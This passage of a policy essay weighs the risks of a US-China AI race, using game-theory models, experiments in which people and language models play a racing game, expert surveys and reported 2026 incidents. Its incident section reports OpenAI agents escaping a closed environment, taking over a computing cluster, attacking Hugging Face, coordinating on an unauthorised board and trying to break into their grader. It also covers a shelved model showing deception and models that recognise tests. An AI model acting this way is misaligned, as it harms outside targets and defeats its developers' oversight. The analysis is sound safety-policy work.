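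Xi's phrase expresses the goal of keeping AI under human control but contains no estimate of how hard that will be. Someone who puts the race risk at 5 per cent can want that control as sincerely as someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent.

A rival's worried statements are also weak evidence of which kind of rival it is, because every kind gains if the other side holds back. At a race risk of 5 per cent and a ratio of 0.5, American restraint raises the expected value for a reciprocator from 0.57 to 0.8 and for a defector from 0.57 to 0.975, so a defector has even more reason to sound worried.

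What officials write for their own side is therefore better evidence of their beliefs than what they tell foreigners. Qiushi, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, has published an article on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. Its main readers are party members, so frightening Americans is a less likely motive. Still, the article shows only that the party is willing to discuss the idea, not that its leaders expect it to happen or have estimated the danger. The Global Times article is weaker evidence of belief because the paper published it in English, presumably for foreign readers.

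A rival's conduct may be the best evidence of its view of alignment. Qi cites a JPMorgan analysis of two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came close to the American frontier and which anyone can download. A company cannot recall a model that strangers have copied, so developers who thought their models might soon escape control would hesitate to release them. The releases therefore suggest that these companies see little danger of losing control of their present models. They are weaker evidence of what the companies expect from superintelligence, and the companies also have a strong commercial reason to give models away. Few Chinese laboratories have published safety evaluations, but this is also ambiguous evidence, since a laboratory may test its models without publishing the results.

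Chinese leaders probably recognise loss of control as a possible danger, but nothing they have said shows whether they would put the race risk above 20 or 40 per cent. Actions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence. If Beijing delayed a leading Chinese model for safety reasons, or let foreign inspectors into a data centre, it would give up an advantage that a state only pretending to worry would want to keep.

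### Whether players race less when the danger is greater

A rival that believes in the danger may still not act on it. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han partly tests this, because its players knew how high their own risk could go.

In each round, both players earned 1 unit if they both moved safely and 2 if they both moved unsafely. If their moves differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever had gone furthest by the end won 100 units, or 50 in a tie. A winner's risk of a setback was the group's maximum risk multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, so a winner in the 60 per cent group who had made half of their moves unsafely ran a 30 per cent risk. A winner who had a setback lost everything, but the loser ran no risk.

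A simplified version of the game shows how much the maximum risk should matter. In this version, each player is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, and the race lasts nine rounds, the average length. The table gives a player's expected earnings, then how often people actually chose the unsafe move from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Required trust | Unsafe moves in the experiment |
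|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | no level is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 3% | 56% |

At a maximum of 60 per cent, safe play is the better bet only for someone who is fairly confident that the other player will be safe too. At 90 per cent it is the better bet for nearly everyone. But the players made unsafe moves equally often in both groups. (Real players could also mix their moves, and a single unsafe move against a safe opponent would have paid well even at 90 per cent. The simplified game therefore exaggerates how safe a calculating player would have been.)

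The players did move unsafely more often when the maximum was only 10 per cent. That result is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers added the 10 per cent group later and a larger share of it was South African. South Africans made up 69 per cent of that group, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

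There is more evidence that the players responded to each other, but it also depends on the method. In the main analysis, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would move unsafely next. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, an opponent's unsafe move multiplied the odds by only about 1.3, and the result just missed statistical significance.

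Falling behind has a more limited effect than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest version of the main analysis, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter when both players had just moved safely. After a player's own unsafe move, this pattern disappeared and, if anything, reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, since each move depends on everything before it.

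On balance, the players seem to have responded more to their opponent's last move than to the size of the risk. If governments behave the same way, a visible act of restraint may do more to slow a rival than another warning about the risk. It is far from certain that they would, because the players were risking only a bonus of a few pounds.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the game, each against copies of itself. The table shows how often five of the models chose the unsafe move across ten races at each level of risk.

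| Model | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models raced less as the risk rose, and the two GPT models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing the unsafe move almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People also varied more than each model did, a difference that the averages hide and that gives the paper its title. At each level of risk, individual people ranged from nearly always safe to nearly always unsafe, while each model stayed within a fairly narrow range.

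Pham and colleagues then measured which facts about the race best predicted the next move. For people, the opponent's last move carried 48 per cent of the predictive weight, the gap between the players 14 per cent, and the maximum risk 12 per cent. The opponent's last move also carried the most weight for Claude Sonnet 5, while the maximum risk carried the most for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. But the predictions for people were right only 54 per cent of the time on a measure where guessing scores 50, so the human percentages are shares of a very small effect.

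The researchers also ran races between three, four and five copies of the same model. GPT-5 nano chose the unsafe move 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4 nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, though the payoffs also changed with that number.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and got expected payoffs right only 17 per cent. Rewording the instructions to describe a company's executive as risk-loving instead of cautious raised GPT-5.4 nano's rate of unsafe moves by 98 percentage points, whereas changing the actual risk shifted it by no more than eight.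 A government that used such models to rehearse a race with Beijing could therefore get very different answers depending on how it worded the instructions.

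## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 says about the difficulty of alignment

The argument so far has assumed that officials know the race risk, but nobody has measured it. Nobody knows how much the danger falls when developers take more time either, and this matters nearly as much. In the worked example, a race is worth 0.24 when the race risk is 60 per cent. Mutual restraint is worth 0.8 if the extra time removes the danger and 0.32 if it removes none of it, so the loss from false suspicion could be anything from 0.08 to 0.56. Evidence that alignment is hard therefore supports restraint only if there is also some reason to think more time would help.

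### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace, who devised the suicide race described earlier, leads the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers given in October 2023 by 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. Each person saw at most one of three questions about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The figures in the table come from a preprint with the same title by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

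| Cause of the catastrophe in the question | Respondents | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |

The last question comes closest to loss of control. The middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points, and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

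The median estimate for extinction from inability to control AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so can't be more likely. Describing how extinction would happen apparently made it seem more probable, so wording alone may shift such estimates by a factor of two.

None of the questions mentioned a race, so respondents had to average over futures with and without one. If a researcher thinks a race is as likely as not, and that restraint would be a quarter as risky as racing, their answer will be 62.5 per cent of the risk they see in racing. An answer of 10 per cent then implies a race risk of 16 per cent, and an answer of 19 per cent implies about 30 per cent. Anyone who thinks racing adds danger should therefore treat the survey as a low estimate of the race risk.

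Grace and colleagues also asked about alignment directly, summarising the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Of those who answered, 57 per cent thought this problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI. This only compares alignment with other AI problems, and even the hardest of them could be solved in time.

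A question about speed bears more closely on what restraint would achieve. Respondents were asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, if any change in speed affected all projects equally. Slower progress on those terms would amount to mutual restraint without cheating. About 35 per cent preferred slower progress, 38 per cent faster, and the rest the current speed. So the researchers took the danger seriously but did not agree that slowing down would help, or at least that it would help enough to be worth the lost benefits.

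The survey has other limits. Only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, although Grace and colleagues looked for signs that this had distorted the results and found no large effect. Only about one in ten respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of AI smarter than people. Other groups have given much lower estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The answers also predate everything that AI agents did in 2026. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but she had not yet published the results when she wrote about its methods in October 2025.

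A newer survey comes closer to measuring the effect of speed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that by 2100 an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert's forecast is 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 per cent if it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

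The lower figure is a fifth of the higher one, close to the assumption that restraint carries a quarter of the race risk. But the experts compared weaker AI with stronger AI in 2030, not careful and hurried ways of building the same systems. Their definition of catastrophe also includes deaths from war and misuse. The forecasts somewhat support the idea that time reduces the danger, but they don't show how much of the reduction would come from better alignment.

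*Prioritizing risks from AI*, another study from 2026, surveyed 272 experts and reports a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes under business as usual. Financial losses of $100 billion are enough to count as catastrophic, so the figure has little bearing on the race risk or the value of time.

### Agents that attacked real targets

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment where the company was running them. According to IFP, they took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. One or two agents seemed responsible at first, but METR later found that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an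 unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past a common test of hacking ability. Amodei adds that some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and that the agents tried to break into the system that graded them.

This resembles the agent that learned to run to the coin's old position, except that these agents could do far more in pursuit of the wrong goal. The incident met two of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control: the agents tended to act against the developer's wishes, and their setting allowed it. The third condition, enough ability to undermine human control permanently, was missing, and the damage was small. The incident is therefore a good reason to raise an estimate of the race risk, especially for someone who had thought that serious misalignment was only a theory. It is weaker evidence about whether more time would have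 prevented it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

Anthropic had similar but milder trouble. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026, so the company widened it to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

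These four cases are weak evidence about the race risk, because a model that attacks a target it has been told is simulated wouldn't necessarily attack a real one. They are better evidence about how more time would help a developer, who could use it to check the connection before the test. The first search was also incomplete partly because Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to assess that incident separately. A model attacking a target it knew to be real would be much stronger evidence that alignment is hard.

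### A model OpenAI did not release

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Milwaukee Sun) reports that OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to carry out more complex tasks without human help. The company planned to release it in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty in keeping to authorised tasks.

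The decision is evidence for both sides. Two months after an embarrassing incident, a leading company trained a model that was more capable but not well enough aligned to release, which suggests that alignment does not simply improve with capability. But the company tested the model, saw the problem and gave up a launch despite intense competition, which supports the view that careful developers can manage the danger. The cancellation therefore lowers the race risk from developers ignoring bad results, but not the risk from problems their tests would miss.

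The cancellation's effect on safety depends on how OpenAI used the time. Even a short delay helped if its developers fixed what was wrong with the model. Better test results from a later model should lower an estimate of the race risk only a little, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave worse elsewhere. They should lower it even less if the later model recognises tests more often than its predecessors did.

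### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophe from misalignment in its current models is unlikely. As one step in the argument, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere but has gone unnoticed. It bases this on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, the training processes it used, and tests of the finished models. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can support a stronger conclusion if they fail for different reasons. A model that recognises tests could undermine more than one of these kinds of evidence. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities and tendencies change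 suddenly as models grow.

METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

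The review's verdict is sometimes reassuring about weak models, but the race risk concerns systems powerful enough to escape control. A weak model's failure to cause a catastrophe is almost no evidence of how those systems would behave. The review is more useful for judging timing. If people are safe because models have limited ability, the period in which mistakes do little harm will end once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

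AI's ability to do AI research may be improving quickly. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. But it also notes that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI had shown no recent acceleration in general ability as of August, and that full automation might only keep progress at its present rate.

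### AI systems that do alignment research

The most encouraging sign comes from using AI for safety research. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days.

This result mainly affects how useful extra time would be. If AI agents can do in a week what would take people far longer, a one-year slowdown could allow many years' worth of alignment research. Carlsmith hopes for this when he asks that restraint leave room for AI to do such work. Amodei gives another reason why time is more useful now than in 2023. He describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into how alignment succeeds and fails.

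Two things limit the optimism. First, a percentage improvement on a problem that researchers can measure gives no assurance about unknown problems, and the dangerous failures may be ones that a capable model hides. Second, the same models can speed up the development of more capable AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, companies are safe as long as capabilities stay within what safety research can handle, so faster safety research helps only if it gains on capabilities. Companies in an unrestrained race could use nearly all of this new labour for speed, but in a slowdown they could put more of it into safety. This is a better argument for restraint than the experiment provides by itself.

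### Choosing without knowing the race risk

Given this evidence, an official could reasonably be unsure whether alignment will be quite easy or very hard. The official might, for example, give equal chances to a race risk of 2 per cent and one of 60 per cent.

| Race risk | Cost of false trust | Cost of false suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.390 | 0.212 |
| 60% | 0.100 | 0.560 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.245 | 0.386 |
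| 31% | 0.245 | 0.386 |

The last two rows match because an unsure official can use the average race risk. In both, false suspicion is the worse mistake and the required trust is 39 per cent.

False suspicion becomes the worse mistake once the official gives the figure of 60 per cent a chance of more than 28 per cent, even if the pessimistic case remains the less likely one. So someone who is 70 per cent confident that alignment is easy should still fear false suspicion more. If this person planned only for the most likely case, a race risk of 2 per cent, they would set the required trust much too high, at 65 per cent instead of the 49 per cent that follows from the true average risk.

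The same reasoning applies to the survey. An official who considers each of the 661 answers about control equally likely to be right should use their mean of 19 per cent, not their median of 10 per cent. The weak conclusion starts at 18 per cent, just below the mean but well above the median. Neither figure is an estimate of the race risk, but the choice between them changes which mistake looks worse.

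The average race risk is not enough to show which mistake is worse if the value of extra time depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose the race risk is 60 per cent in one case because alignment is impossible there. Restraint would then leave the danger at 60 per cent, and so would letting the rival race alone. The average loss from false suspicion falls from 0.386 to 0.146, while the average loss from false trust rises from 0.245 to 0.275. False trust is now the worse mistake, though the average race risk is still 31 per cent. Evidence about automated safety research may therefore matter as much to the choice as the attack on Hugging Face.

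### The value of waiting to find out

An official who is unsure about alignment may not have to decide now. Suppose the official sees a 30 per cent chance that the rival would reciprocate. That is below the required 39 per cent, so racing is the better choice if the official must choose now and for good. But suppose a year of research would reveal whether the race risk is 2 or 60 per cent, and the rival would gain no ground during that year.

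| What the official does | Value if the race risk is 2% | Value if the race risk is 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at once | 0.588 | 0.240 | 0.414 |
| Holds back whatever the research finds | 0.379 | 0.338 | 0.358 |
| Holds back for a year, then chooses | 0.588 (races) | 0.338 (keeps holding back) | 0.463 |

Waiting is worth 0.049 more than racing at once, although holding back permanently is worse than either. Waiting is better because a government that holds back can still start racing later, whereas one that has lost control of its AI can't go back and choose to wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

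Waiting for research is worthwhile only if the results could change the decision. An official who is certain that the rival is a defector would race whether the danger was 2 per cent or 60 per cent, because the strong conclusion starts only at 80 per cent, so that official gains nothing by waiting. Misleading results also reduce the gain from waiting. If models that recognise tests make the danger look small in half of the cases where it is really 60 per cent, the gain falls by half.

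A lead that may not last is a reason against waiting. If the rival uses the year to get ahead, the official's chance of winning a later race will fall below 50 per cent. In this example, waiting is still better if that chance stays above 37.5 per cent. Below that, the loss of position outweighs the value of the information. Holding back is then partly irreversible too, because a government may never recover a lead it gives up.

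Some people conclude that a government should hurry now, while AI is too weak to escape control, and be cautious later. IFP wants the United States to extend its lead through chip controls and better security, to gain more time and leverage to manage the risks. Suppose a year of speed raises the official's chance of winning a later race to 60 per cent, and the research still arrives in time. Hurrying now is then worth 0.502, more than waiting. But if watching a year of racing cuts the chance that the rival would reciprocate from 30 to 10 per cent, the plan is worth only 0.469, barely more than waiting, and the official ends up racing even if the race risk proves to be 60 per cent. Chip controls might damage trust less than faster development would, though Chinese commentators already describe them as containment.

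Hurrying first and waiting for evidence both require a government to notice when AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. IFP proposes setting thresholds in advance. If automated research crossed one, companies would have incentives to move computing power and staff from the riskiest work into safety research or into spreading the use of existing AI. People who disagree about how far automation will go could accept such a rule, because those who expect no danger also expect the rule never to apply. The difficulty is measuring automation quickly enough. On 5 November, nearly four months after the date in question, METR published its view that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold.
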